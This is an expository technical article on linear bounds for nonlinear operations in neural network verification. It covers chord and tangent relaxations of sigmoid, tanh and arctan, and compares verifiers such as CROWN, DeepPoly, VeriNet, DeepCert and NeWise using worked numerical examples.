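# Linear bounds for smooth activations, max-pooling, products, normalization and softmax in neural network verification

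## What a linear bound is and how a verifier uses it

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. A typical requirement is that an image classifier must give a certain photograph the same label after any change of at most 1/255 in the brightness of each pixel. Testing can find an altered image that violates this requirement, but it cannot prove that none exists, because there are far too many altered images to run through the network one by one. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, so it has to deal with all of these images at once.

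A neural network computes its output through a long chain of simple operations. Many are weighted sums, which are easy to handle because finding the smallest value of a weighted sum over a box of inputs takes one line of arithmetic. The nonlinear operations between the sums are harder. The most common is ReLU, which returns max(0, x). Others are the smooth sigmoid and tanh curves, max-pooling (taking the largest of several values), products, normalization and softmax. A *linear bound*, or linear relaxation, on such an operation is a pair of linear functions, one never above the operation and one never below it over a stated range of inputs. These functions may include a constant term, as in 2x + 1. Once a verifier replaces every nonlinear operation with such a pair, only linear functions remain, and chaining them gives a single linear function of the network's input.

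### The statement to prove

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, set the problem up as follows. The network f computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input x₀ whose correct class is c, the margin is

h(x) = min over i ≠ c of [f_c(x) − f_i(x)].

h(x) is positive exactly when class c scores higher than every other class. The verifier has to show that h(x) > 0 for every x in the box around x₀, where each coordinate differs from that of x₀ by at most ε. In practice it can check the other classes one at a time, so that h becomes the difference between two scores.

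A linear bound is *sound* if no input in its range violates it. If all the bounds are sound and together they show that h is at least 0.2 on the box, then the network is robust there, even if the bounds are crude. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because a computed bound of −0.3 is consistent with a true minimum of −0.3 or of 2.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it terminates on every query. A verifier that relies only on linear bounds is sound but does not settle every query, so some runs end with "unknown".

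### Why verifiers settle for bounds

The alternative would be to compute the minimum of h exactly. This is possible in principle for ReLU networks, but the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed counterexample is quick to check but every known method of finding one takes time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof of NP-completeness and identified the number of ReLU nodes as the source of the hardness. The problem is hard even when the weights and biases take only three values, of different signs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it is also NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer.

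The exact problem is harder with smooth functions. Isac and colleagues consider networks that may contain ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They prove that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. That problem, open since the 1950s, asks for an algorithm that decides every first-order statement about the real numbers written with addition, multiplication, order and eˣ. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists its status as unknown, and a key step in the results of *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, dated June 2026, depends on an unproved conjecture. It is therefore unknown whether any exact method, however slow, can verify all these networks.

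Other smooth functions have more familiar complexity lower bounds. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) reports that the exact question becomes ∃ℝ-hard for many common nonlinear activations. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, and probably harder. Bournez and colleagues cite a theorem of Wurm's that covers ELU (a ReLU with an exponential left half), the Gaussian and arctan, but its named examples don't include sigmoid or tanh.

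Much of this extra difficulty comes from borderline cases. The problem is easier if the verifier only has to distinguish networks with some output within a distance δ of the forbidden region from networks whose outputs all stay more than 2δ away. Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is then NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), as it is for ReLU. That is still too hard to solve exactly at scale, so verifiers use bounds.

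### Back-substitution

Back-substitution turns the bounds on single operations into a bound on the margin. It starts at the output and moves towards the input. Suppose the verifier has already reached an inequality

h ≥ a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ + k,

where each yⱼ is the output of a nonlinear operation with input zⱼ, and suppose that over the range of zⱼ the operation obeys

sⱼzⱼ + tⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ Sⱼzⱼ + Tⱼ.

To keep the inequality true, the verifier may replace each term aⱼyⱼ only with something no larger. If aⱼ is positive, it uses the lower bound on yⱼ, and the term becomes aⱼ(sⱼzⱼ + tⱼ). If aⱼ is negative, the term is smallest when yⱼ is largest, so the verifier uses the upper bound, and the term becomes aⱼ(Sⱼzⱼ + Tⱼ). The right-hand side is now linear in the z's. Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before, and substituting that sum loses no precision. The verifier then collects the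 coefficients and repeats the step one layer further back.

At the end it holds one linear function of the network's input, a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + k, that lies below h on the whole box. Its minimum there has a closed form, because each coordinate can move independently to whichever end of its interval does the most harm:

a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|) + k.

If this number is positive, the proof is finished. Exchanging the two lines in the same procedure gives an upper bound. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, with two lines per neuron and under mild conditions, back-substitution gives the same bound as a general linear-programming solver but takes far less computation.

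### The ReLU case, and why input ranges matter

Let [l, u] be the *input range* of a ReLU, an interval that contains every value its input can take. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is simply x, and if u ≤ 0 it is simply 0, so neither case needs an approximation. When l < 0 < u, the upper bound is the chord, the straight line through the function's values at the two ends:

u(x − l)/(u − l).

Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU, because it is at most x for positive inputs and at most 0 for negative inputs. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the range at zero and treat the halves separately. The ReLU is exactly linear on each half, so that neuron contributes no further error.

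A small network shows the whole calculation. Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the margin be

h = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 3.

Both z's have the range [−2, 2]. The first ReLU has a positive coefficient and takes its lower bound αz₁; the second has a negative coefficient and takes its chord, z₂/2 + 1. Substituting gives

h ≥ αz₁ − z₂/2 + 2 = (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ + 2.

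For every α from 0 to ½, the lower bound has a minimum of 1 over the box, which proves that the margin is positive. This is also the true minimum of h, reached at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. With α = 1 the lower line is still sound, but the same formula gives a minimum of 0, which does not prove that the margin is positive.

If the verifier had only the looser range [−4, 4] for z₂, the chord would become z₂/2 + 2, one unit higher than before, and the best bound on h would drop from 1 to 0. Every step would still be sound, but the verifier could no longer prove the property with this bound.

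In this example the ranges were exact because z₁ and z₂ are plain sums of the inputs. Deeper in a network, the verifier computes each inner neuron's range by treating the neuron as an output and running back-substitution from it, once for the lower end and once for the upper. Each run needs the ranges of all earlier neurons, so the verifier works forwards from the input and does a new backward pass at every layer. Kern and colleagues put the running time at O(L²) for a network of L layers.

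This recursion also spreads looseness through the network. A range that is too wide in layer 2 gives looser bounding lines there, which widen the ranges in layer 3, and so on to the output. With ReLU, a loose range can also make the verifier approximate a neuron that needs no approximation, as when a true range of [0.1, 2] is computed as [−0.1, 2]. A range that is too narrow is worse, because it leaves out inputs that do occur, and a bound built on it may be false for them.

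### Linear bounds in competition

Researchers have compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2026. It combines back-substitution on graphics processors with branch and bound, which repeatedly splits ranges into smaller ones. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported a fourth consecutive win for Huan Zhang's team at the University of Illinois. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, also list α,β-CROWN first.

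A tool earns 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2026 α,β-CROWN scored 2344.0 on the 24 benchmarks of the regular track and 600, the maximum, on the six of the extended track. Vibecheck came second in both, with 2278.6 and 574. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Like α,β-CROWN, it relies on bound propagation and tunes the slopes of its ReLU bounds.

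The 2026 results also give a rough idea of how much linear bounds can prove without splitting. SuperSimple, an entry its author meant as a baseline, looks for counterexamples and then tries back-substitution, first with fixed bounds and then with tuned ones. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties on the regular track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Splitting does not account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results on fewer benchmarks.

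### What ReLU makes easy

Smooth functions lack several properties that make ReLU easier to handle. Splitting a sigmoid's input range leaves a curve on each side, though a less curved one, so the verifier may have to split again. Shi and colleagues point out that the best splitting point for a general function depends on the range, whereas zero is the only reasonable one for a ReLU. The lower line also takes more work. For ReLU, every admissible slope has the same constant, zero, but for a curve, each change of slope requires a new constant that has to be derived or computed. A chord can also cross a curve that bends both ways, and then it is not a valid bound.

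Operations with several inputs raise further difficulties. The inputs of a product xy range over a rectangle, and its linear bounds are planes. A plane can pass through three chosen points, but the rectangle has four corners, so the chord has no direct counterpart. Halving the range of x leaves the product as nonlinear as before on each half. One value may also feed several operations. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the cell state enters both a multiplication and a tanh, so splitting its range changes the bounds on both.

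Max-pooling is piecewise linear, like ReLU, but takes several inputs, four for a 2×2 window. Its kinks lie wherever two or more inputs tie for the largest value, rather than at a fixed value of one input as in ReLU, so splitting one input's range at a fixed value does not generally remove them. The operation becomes linear once the lower bound of one input is at least as large as the upper bound of every other input.

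### Chords and tangents

Most of the bounds for smooth functions of one variable come from chords and tangents. On an interval where the function is convex, meaning its slope never decreases, the chord lies above the function and every tangent lies below it. On an interval where the function is concave, meaning its slope never increases, the chord lies below the function and every tangent lies above it.

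The function eˣ on [0, 1] is convex. Its chord is 1 + (e − 1)x, or about 1 + 1.718x, and this is the upper bound. For the lower bound the verifier can choose any point p in the range and take the tangent there, eᵖ(1 + x − p). Two choices of p give these values:

| x | tangent at 0 | tangent at ½ | eˣ | chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ½ | 1.500 | 1.649 | 1.649 | 1.859 |
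| 1 | 2.000 | 2.473 | 2.718 | 2.718 |

The tangent at 0 is exact at the left end and 0.718 too low at the right. The tangent at ½ is 0.176 too low at the left end and 0.245 too low at the right. Neither tangent is tighter at every point, so choosing p requires a criterion, such as the area between the bounds or the final bound on the network's output. The chord is the best linear upper bound, because no straight line that stays above eˣ on this range is lower than the chord at any point.

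The natural logarithm, for example, is concave, so on [1, e] its chord (x − 1)/(e − 1) is the lower bound, and any tangent, such as x − 1, is an upper bound.

A chord of eˣ is an upper bound only between its endpoints. For example, the chord over [0, 1] reaches 3.58 at x = 1.5, where eˣ is 4.48. A tangent to eˣ is a lower bound everywhere because the function is convex. A sigmoid is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, so when its input range extends far enough on both sides, the chord and some tangents cross the curve and are no longer bounds.

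## Bounding sigmoid and tanh with tangents and chords

The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and has its inflection point at zero. Like tanh and arctan, it is *S-shaped*, meaning that it increases everywhere and is convex to the left of a single inflection point and concave to the right.

If an input range [l, u] lies on one side of the inflection point, the rules for convex and concave functions apply unchanged. A verifier can handle every range, including those that contain the inflection point, by comparing three slopes. One is the slope of the chord,

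k = [σ(u) − σ(l)]/(u − l),

and the others are the slopes of the curve at the two ends, σ′(l) and σ′(u). For the sigmoid, σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so the end slopes cost almost nothing once the verifier has the end values.

### Testing the chord

The chord is a valid upper bound exactly when k ≤ σ′(u), and a valid lower bound exactly when k ≤ σ′(l). Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) prove the upper-bound test, which their verifier VeriNet uses, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*.

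To see why the test works, let g be the curve minus the chord, so g is zero at both ends of the range. If k ≤ σ′(u), then g is not falling at u. The slope of g can only decrease from left to right on the concave part of the range, so g is not falling anywhere on that part. Since g ends at zero, it is never positive there. On the convex part, g lies on or below the straight line between its values at the ends of that part, neither of which is positive. The chord is therefore never below the curve. If instead k > σ′(u), then g is falling at u, where it is zero, so g is positive just before u and the chord is below the curve there. Reflecting the argument gives the test for the lower bound.

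The chord cannot pass both tests. Its slope k is the average slope of the curve over the range, and an S-shaped curve is flattest at one of the two ends, so at least one end is flatter than the chord. This leaves three cases. Wu and Zhang (2021), in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*, set them out for their verifier DeepCert:

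| Slopes | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| k ≤ σ′(u) | chord | tangent |
| k ≤ σ′(l) | tangent | chord |
| k larger than both | tangent through (l, σ(l)), touching right of zero | tangent through (u, σ(u)), touching left of zero |

A range that crosses zero can fall into any of the three cases. On [−1, 4] the sigmoid rises from 0.269 to 0.982, so the chord's slope is k = 0.143. The sigmoid's own slope is 0.197 at −1 and 0.018 at 4. The chord 0.143x + 0.412 is a valid lower bound, even though the curve is convex between −1 and 0, because the curve starts out steeper than the chord and stays above it until they meet at x = 4. With the right end fixed at 4, the chord remains a lower bound for any left end down to about −1.54.

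### Placing the tangent

When the chord is the lower line, the upper line is a tangent, and the verifier must set the point where it touches the curve. On the range [1, 3], for example, the sigmoid is concave, so the chord, 0.111x + 0.620, is a lower bound and the tangent at any point of the range is an upper bound. The tangent at the midpoint, x = 2, is 0.105x + 0.671, which is 0.045 above the sigmoid at the left end of the range and 0.033 above it at the right.

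The tangent at the midpoint m = (l + u)/2 gives the smallest area between the upper line and the curve. The area under the curve is fixed, and the area under the line equals the width u − l times the line's height at m, so the best upper line is the one that is lowest at m. No upper bound can be lower than σ(m) at m, and the tangent has that height there. Henriksen and Lomuscio find the same point by differentiating the area with respect to the touching point. They write it as (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)), which simplifies to m.

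On [1, 3], the area between the chord and the tangent is 0.078 when the tangent is taken at the midpoint, 0.172 when it is taken at 1, and 0.131 at 3.

DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to the chord instead. Its touching point d satisfies σ′(d) = k, which for the sigmoid has a closed solution:

σ(d) = [1 + √(1 − 4k)]/2, d = ln[σ(d)/(1 − σ(d))].

On [1, 3] this gives d = 1.93, and the area exceeds the minimum by less than one percent.

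If the range crosses zero, a tangent that touches the curve to the right of zero may still cross the convex part. The tangent is a valid upper bound exactly when it is at or above the curve at l. This is because it is never below the curve on the concave part, and a line that is at or above a convex curve at both ends of an interval is at or above it throughout. On [−1, 4], the tangent at the midpoint, 1.5, has height 0.445 at x = −1, where the sigmoid is 0.269, so it is valid. DeepCert's parallel tangent does not need to be checked at l when the chord is a lower bound, because the tangent lies above the chord and the chord meets the curve at l.

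On [−2, 2] the midpoint tangent fails. It touches at zero and has height 0 at x = −2, where the sigmoid is 0.119.

### Searching for the tangent through the opposite endpoint

As the touching point d moves right from zero, the tangent's height at l rises steadily. The first valid tangent is the one that passes exactly through the left endpoint of the curve, and its touching point solves

σ(d) − σ(l) = σ′(d)(d − l).

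Call the solution d\*. Touching points from d\* to u give valid upper lines, while those between 0 and d\* do not. When the midpoint tangent is invalid, the tangent at d\* gives the smallest area, because moving the touching point further right raises the line at the midpoint. By symmetry, the lower line passes through (u, σ(u)) and touches the curve to the left of zero.

The equation mixes exponentials with d itself and has no solution in elementary functions, so the verifier finds d\* by bisection. If the chord is not a valid upper bound, d\* lies between 0 and u, and the search can start from that interval. On [−2, 2] the first trial point is 1. The tangent there has height 0.141 at x = −2, which is above the sigmoid's value of 0.119, so d\* is at most 1. The tangent at 0.5 has height 0.035 at x = −2, which is too low, so d\* is more than 0.5. After twenty halvings the interval is about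 two millionths wide. The verifier then uses the tangent at the right end, which is known to be high enough at x = −2, so the bound is sound but may be slightly looser than the tangent at d\*.

VeriNet reaches the same point in fewer steps. It starts at z₀ = u, draws the line from (l, σ(l)) to (z₀, σ(z₀)), and moves to the point z₁ > 0 where the curve has the same slope as that line. It then repeats this from z₁. DeepCert's parallel-tangent formula gives each new point exactly. On [−2, 2] the sequence is 2, 1.068, 0.920, 0.917. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that the sequence decreases and never falls below d\*, so in exact arithmetic the verifier can stop after any step and still have a valid bound.

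The search needs to be fast because a verifier repeats it for thousands of neurons, and again whenever branch and bound changes their ranges. Precomputed tables remove much of this work. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a binary search over stored sigmoid values, which avoids computing new exponentials at every step. A table can also store the touching points, since d\* depends on l and not on u. Rounding l down to the nearest entry gives a slightly larger touching point, whose tangent is still a valid bound.

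### Two ways to bound the sigmoid on [−2, 2]

On this range k = 0.190, while the curve's slope at each end is only 0.105, so the chord is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The search gives d\* = 0.917 for the upper line and −0.917 for the lower one. The two tangents have the same slope because the range is symmetric:

0.204x + 0.473 ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.204x + 0.527.

The vertical gap between the two lines is about 0.055. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints the lower intercept as 0.472, which keeps the lower bound valid. With the slope rounded to 0.204, an upper intercept of 0.527 puts the upper line 0.0002 below the sigmoid at x = −2, so it is not a valid bound. An implementation therefore has to round upper lines up and lower lines down.

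A cheaper rule needs no search. It comes from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, who built it into their verifier DeepPoly. For a range that crosses zero, let s be the smaller of σ′(l) and σ′(u). The lower line starts at the left endpoint of the curve and the upper line ends at the right endpoint, both with slope s:

σ(l) + s(x − l) ≤ σ(x) ≤ σ(u) + s(x − u).

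The bounds hold because an S-shaped curve is flattest at one end of the range, so s is no larger than the curve's slope anywhere in the range. The lower line meets the curve at l and rises no faster than the curve going right, so it stays below the curve. The upper line meets the curve at u and falls no faster than the curve going left, so it stays above the curve.

On [−2, 2] the rule gives

0.105x + 0.329 ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.105x + 0.671,

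with a gap of about 0.34, more than six times that of the two tangents. The rule becomes worse as the range widens, because s approaches zero and the lines become nearly horizontal. On [−1, 4] the lower line reaches only 0.357 at x = 4, where the sigmoid is 0.982.

The DeepPoly lines have the advantage of staying within the curve's true output range, here 0.119 to 0.881, whereas the upper tangent reaches 0.935 at x = 2. DeepPoly also stores an interval for each neuron, and its design requires the two lines to stay within it. A smaller gap at one neuron also does not guarantee a better bound on the network's output.

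### From CROWN to DeepCert

The two-tangent construction comes from CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or arctan activations. CROWN chooses the bounding lines by the signs of l and u. If both are positive, the lower line is the chord and the upper line is a tangent at any point of the range. If both are negative, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent. If the signs differ, both lines are tangents, the upper one through the curve's point at l and the lower one through its point at u, and binary search finds where they touch the curve.

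CROWN's sign test does not detect that the chord is a valid lower bound on a range such as [−1, 4]. The tangent through the right endpoint touches the curve at −1.54, outside the range. This tangent is also a valid lower bound, but it lies 0.014 below the chord at x = −1. The CROWN paper gives the chord as an alternative when the touching point lies at or beyond the end of the range, which is equivalent to the slope test. Wu and Zhang nevertheless describe CROWN as using two tangents on every range that crosses zero.

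When Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on fully connected image classifiers of equal size, it took only 16% to 40% longer on networks with tanh, sigmoid or arctan activations than on ReLU networks.

DeepZ appeared in the same year, in Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. It tracks each neuron's value as a linear expression plus error terms, each of which varies over a fixed interval. Bounding an activation adds one new error term, and this forces the upper and lower lines to be parallel. DeepZ also requires them to pass through the endpoints of the curve, as in the DeepPoly rule. With slope λ, the area between the lines is

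[σ(u) − σ(l) − λ(u − l)](u − l).

This shrinks as λ grows, so DeepZ takes the largest sound slope, which is the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints. The resulting lines are optimal only among those that preserve the output range. On [−2, 2] the two tangents are also parallel, and they enclose less than a sixth of the area that DeepZ's lines do.

DeepPoly dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. It uses the same two lines as DeepZ when the range crosses zero, but replaces one of them with the chord when the range is one-sided. The chord is the diagonal of DeepZ's parallelogram, so this replacement halves the area between the lines. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, call DeepPoly algorithmically equivalent to CROWN. This is fair for their back-substitution, but the two methods' sigmoid bounds differ considerably.

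VeriNet added the slope test for the chord and chose the tangent by area, where CROWN had left it open. DeepCert combined the slope test with the parallel tangent. Applying each rule to the three example ranges gives these areas between the upper and lower lines:

| Rule | [1, 3] | [−1, 4] | [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.078 to 0.172, depending on the tangent | 1.20, or 1.16 with the chord | 0.22 |
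| DeepZ | 0.262 | 3.12 | 1.37 |
| DeepPoly | 0.131 | 3.12 | 1.37 |
| VeriNet | 0.078 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| DeepCert | 0.078 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Most of the improvement over CROWN on [−1, 4] comes from the upper line. CROWN's upper tangent must pass through the left endpoint, so it is steep and reaches 1.45 at x = 4, compared with 1.19 for the midpoint tangent and 1.17 for the parallel tangent.

VeriNet and DeepCert give similar bounds on these ranges but can differ on long, lopsided ones. On [−3, 8] the chord is neither an upper nor a lower bound, so DeepCert uses the upper tangent through the left endpoint, which reaches 1.94 at x = 8. VeriNet first tries the tangent at the midpoint, 2.5, which is a valid upper bound here. This line reaches only 1.31 at x = 8 but is much looser than DeepCert's at the left end.

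The tighter lines improved verification results in the papers that introduced them. Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with DeepPoly on sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits. VeriNet proved significantly more cases, which they attribute mainly to its linear bounds. The comparison is not entirely even, because only DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding. Wu and Zhang measured the certified radius, which is the largest input perturbation for which the verifier can prove that the classification stays the same. Their largest reported improvement was a radius 286.3% larger than CROWN's.

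Later tools have kept the basic construction. Luna, for example, divides sigmoid ranges by sign, as CROWN did. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) instead makes the lines adjustable, deriving upper and lower bounds that rotate smoothly around the sigmoid during tuning.

### Tanh and arctan

The slope tests and the tangent search use only the S shape, so they carry over to tanh and arctan with a change of formulas. For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh²(x). A verifier can also reuse its sigmoid code, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. If ay + b is an upper bound on σ(y) over [2l, 2u], then

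4ax + 2b − 1

is an upper bound on tanh(x) over [l, u], and lower bounds convert in the same way. The sigmoid tangents on [−2, 2] thus become tanh bounds on [−1, 1], with slope 0.816 and intercepts of about −0.055 and 0.055. The gap doubles to 0.109 because tanh covers twice the output range.

The slope of arctan is 1/(1 + x²). Setting it equal to k gives the touching point of the parallel upper tangent as d = √(1/k − 1), and the same formula carries out each step of VeriNet's iteration. On [−1, 4] arctan has k = 0.422 and end slopes of 0.5 and 0.059, so the chord is again a lower bound, and the parallel tangent touches at 1.17. The bounds are

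0.422x − 0.363 ≤ arctan(x) ≤ 0.422x + 0.370.

For an S-shaped function whose inflection point is not at zero, such as σ(x − 3), the slope tests stay the same, but the search for the upper tangent begins at the inflection point instead of at zero.

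## Choosing among valid bounds: smallest gap at a neuron or best result for the network

On the range [−2, 2], the two steep tangents to the sigmoid lie much closer together than DeepPoly's flatter lines, but a verifier can prove more about some networks with the flatter lines.

### Measures of tightness

*Neuron-wise tightness* is tightness judged at a single operation. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, call one lower line tighter than another if it is higher at every point strictly inside the input range. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as the steep and flat lower lines on [−2, 2], which cross at x = −1.45. Area, the measure Henriksen and Lomuscio chose for VeriNet, ranks every pair and favors the steep lines by a wide margin.

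Zhang and colleagues, who built the verifier NeWise in 2022, instead define the neuron-wise tightest line as the one that encloses the least area among lines that do not overestimate the range of the sigmoid's outputs. The upper line then has to meet the curve at the right end u, and the lower line at the left end l. NeWise uses the chord wherever it is valid. Otherwise it takes the tangent at u as the upper line and the tangent at l as the lower line.

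On [−2, 2] this gives DeepPoly's flat lines. On lopsided ranges that cross zero, NeWise can be tighter than DeepPoly, which gives both lines the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints. But NeWise's lines enclose more area than VeriNet's on all three example ranges of the previous section. On [−1, 4], the area is 1.56, compared with 0.96 for VeriNet's.

*Network-wise tightness* is a property of all the lines in a network together, based on the bounds they give on its outputs. Let f_L,s and f_U,s be the linear lower and upper bounds on output score s. Zhang and colleagues define a set of lines as tightest if no other sound set gives a larger minimum of f_L,s or a smaller maximum of f_U,s over the input box, for any s. This condition is demanding because the same lines must give the best lower and upper bounds for every score. A verifier can avoid this requirement by choosing separate lines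 for each bound it computes.

### Twenty sigmoid networks

Neuron-wise measures are poor predictors of which verifier will certify more. Zhang and colleagues ran the rules of VeriNet, DeepCert and a third tool, RobustVerifier, on 20 pretrained sigmoid networks. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) or small color photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network, they averaged the certified radius over 100 random images.

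VeriNet had the larger average on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, although each tool's paper had presented its lines as tighter than earlier ones. Their printed averages never differ by more than about 3%. RobustVerifier, which derives its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint of the range, came last on all 20.

Zhang and colleagues compared the input ranges that VeriNet and DeepCert computed inside two networks with five hidden layers to find out why the tool that certifies more differs between networks. On the network where VeriNet certified more, its ranges were mostly narrower, and its advantage grew from layer to layer. On the other network, DeepCert had the narrower ranges. This led them to the output-range rule, because a line that extends beyond one neuron's true output range can widen the input ranges of later neurons.

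### A network with two neurons

A small example from the same paper shows how the better choice depends on the weights. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] and feed two sigmoid neurons, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The difference between the two output scores amounts to

h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂),

and the verifier has to prove it positive. The true minimum is 7σ(−2) − σ(0) = 0.334, at x₁ = x₂ = −1. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), reversing the signs of both inputs turns h into 6 − h, so the true maximum is 5.666.

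Both z's have the range [−2, 2]. For a lower bound on h the verifier needs a lower line sz₁ + t for the first sigmoid and an upper line Sz₂ + T for the second. Substituting them gives

h ≥ (7s − S)x₁ + (7s + S)x₂ + 7t − T.

The slopes s and S are 0.105 for the flat lines and 0.204 for the steep ones, so both coefficients are positive for every combination. The minimum therefore lies at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 0. The bound on h is seven times the height of the first line at −2, minus the height of the second line at 0:

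| Line below σ(z₁) | Line above σ(z₂) | 7 × height at −2 | Height at 0 | Lower bound on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steep | steep | 0.4520 | 0.5273 | −0.0753 |
| flat | flat | 0.8344 | 0.6708 | 0.1636 |
| flat | steep | 0.8344 | 0.5273 | 0.3071 |
| (exact values) | (exact values) | 0.8344 | 0.5000 | 0.3344 |

The steep lines have the least area but do not prove that h is positive. Zhang and colleagues report the output range from these lines as [−0.079, 6.073], after rounding the coefficients to three decimals. The flat lines do prove that h is positive, with a range of [0.164, 5.836]. The paper reports [0.177, 5.817], which is slightly narrower than the range these lines give. The mixture gives [0.307, 5.693], which matches the paper.

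The large weight explains the result. At the worst corner of the box, z₁ is at the left end of its range, where the flat lower line is exact and the steep one is 0.055 too low. The weight of 7 multiplies this error to 0.38. The second neuron's input is in the middle of its range, where the steep upper line is 0.027 too high and the flat one is 0.171 too high. No choice of single lines can improve on the mixture, because a lower line cannot be above the curve at −2, and no line that stays above the sigmoid on [−2, 2] is lower than 0.527 at zero.

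Changing the weight from 7 to 1 reverses the ranking. The true minimum of σ(z₁) − σ(z₂) is −0.462. The steep lines give a lower bound of −0.463, the flat lines −0.552 and the mixture −0.606. With equal slopes, the coefficient of x₁ is zero, and the minimum occurs at z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1, among other points. The steep tangents are almost exact at that point because they touch the curve nearby, at −0.917 and 0.917.

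### Finding the best lines

For a network with one hidden layer, a verifier can compute the best lines. The hidden neurons' input ranges are exact because each input is a weighted sum over a box. The lower bound on the output is a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|) + k, where a and k depend linearly on the slopes and intercepts of the lines. This bound is concave and the valid lines form a convex set, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

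Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent for this search. Their algorithm uses the chord wherever it is valid and treats the touching point of every tangent as a variable. It starts from random points, computes the bound on the output, and moves the points along the gradient for a preset number of rounds. On an MNIST network with a single convolutional filter, the average certified radius was 0.0706, compared with DeepCert's 0.0437, and the running time rose from 0.06 to 0.56 seconds.

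Copying the printed search intervals into an implementation can produce unsound bounds for some ranges that cross zero. Where the chord is a valid bound, the algorithm lets the opposite tangent touch the curve anywhere in the range. On [−1, 4], the tangent at zero has height 0.25 at x = −1, below the sigmoid's value of 0.269, so it is not an upper bound. Only tangents that touch the curve from x = 0.488 to x = 4 are valid upper bounds.

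Lyu and colleagues prove that with more hidden layers the problem is non-convex in general. The slopes in one layer multiply those in the next and can change the sign of a coefficient, and that sign determines whether a neuron's upper or lower line enters the bound. The lines in early layers also affect the input ranges of later neurons, and so determine which lines are valid there. A gradient search may stop at a local optimum, but the bound it finds is still sound as long as every line is valid.

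### Networks without negative weights

NeWise's fixed rule is provably the best for one class of deep networks, without any search. In these networks, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, and the first-layer weights leaving any one input all have the same sign. As one input increases, either all neurons rise or all of them fall, so they all reach their smallest values at the same corner of the input box. At that corner, each neuron's input is at the left end of its range, where NeWise's lower line meets the curve, so no layer introduces any error.

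The resulting range of each output score is exact, but a verifier could find the same range without any lines by running the network on two opposite corners of the box. The theorem also covers only individual scores. Robustness depends on the difference between two scores, and subtracting one of them introduces negative weights, so NeWise's lines need not give the best bound on that difference.

Zhang and colleagues cite malware and spam detection as uses for non-negative networks. The non-negative networks they trained classified about 90% of MNIST images correctly, 85% of Fashion MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10. On the 22 sigmoid networks listed in their main text, NeWise's average certified radius was 2.5% to 65% larger than DeepCert's.

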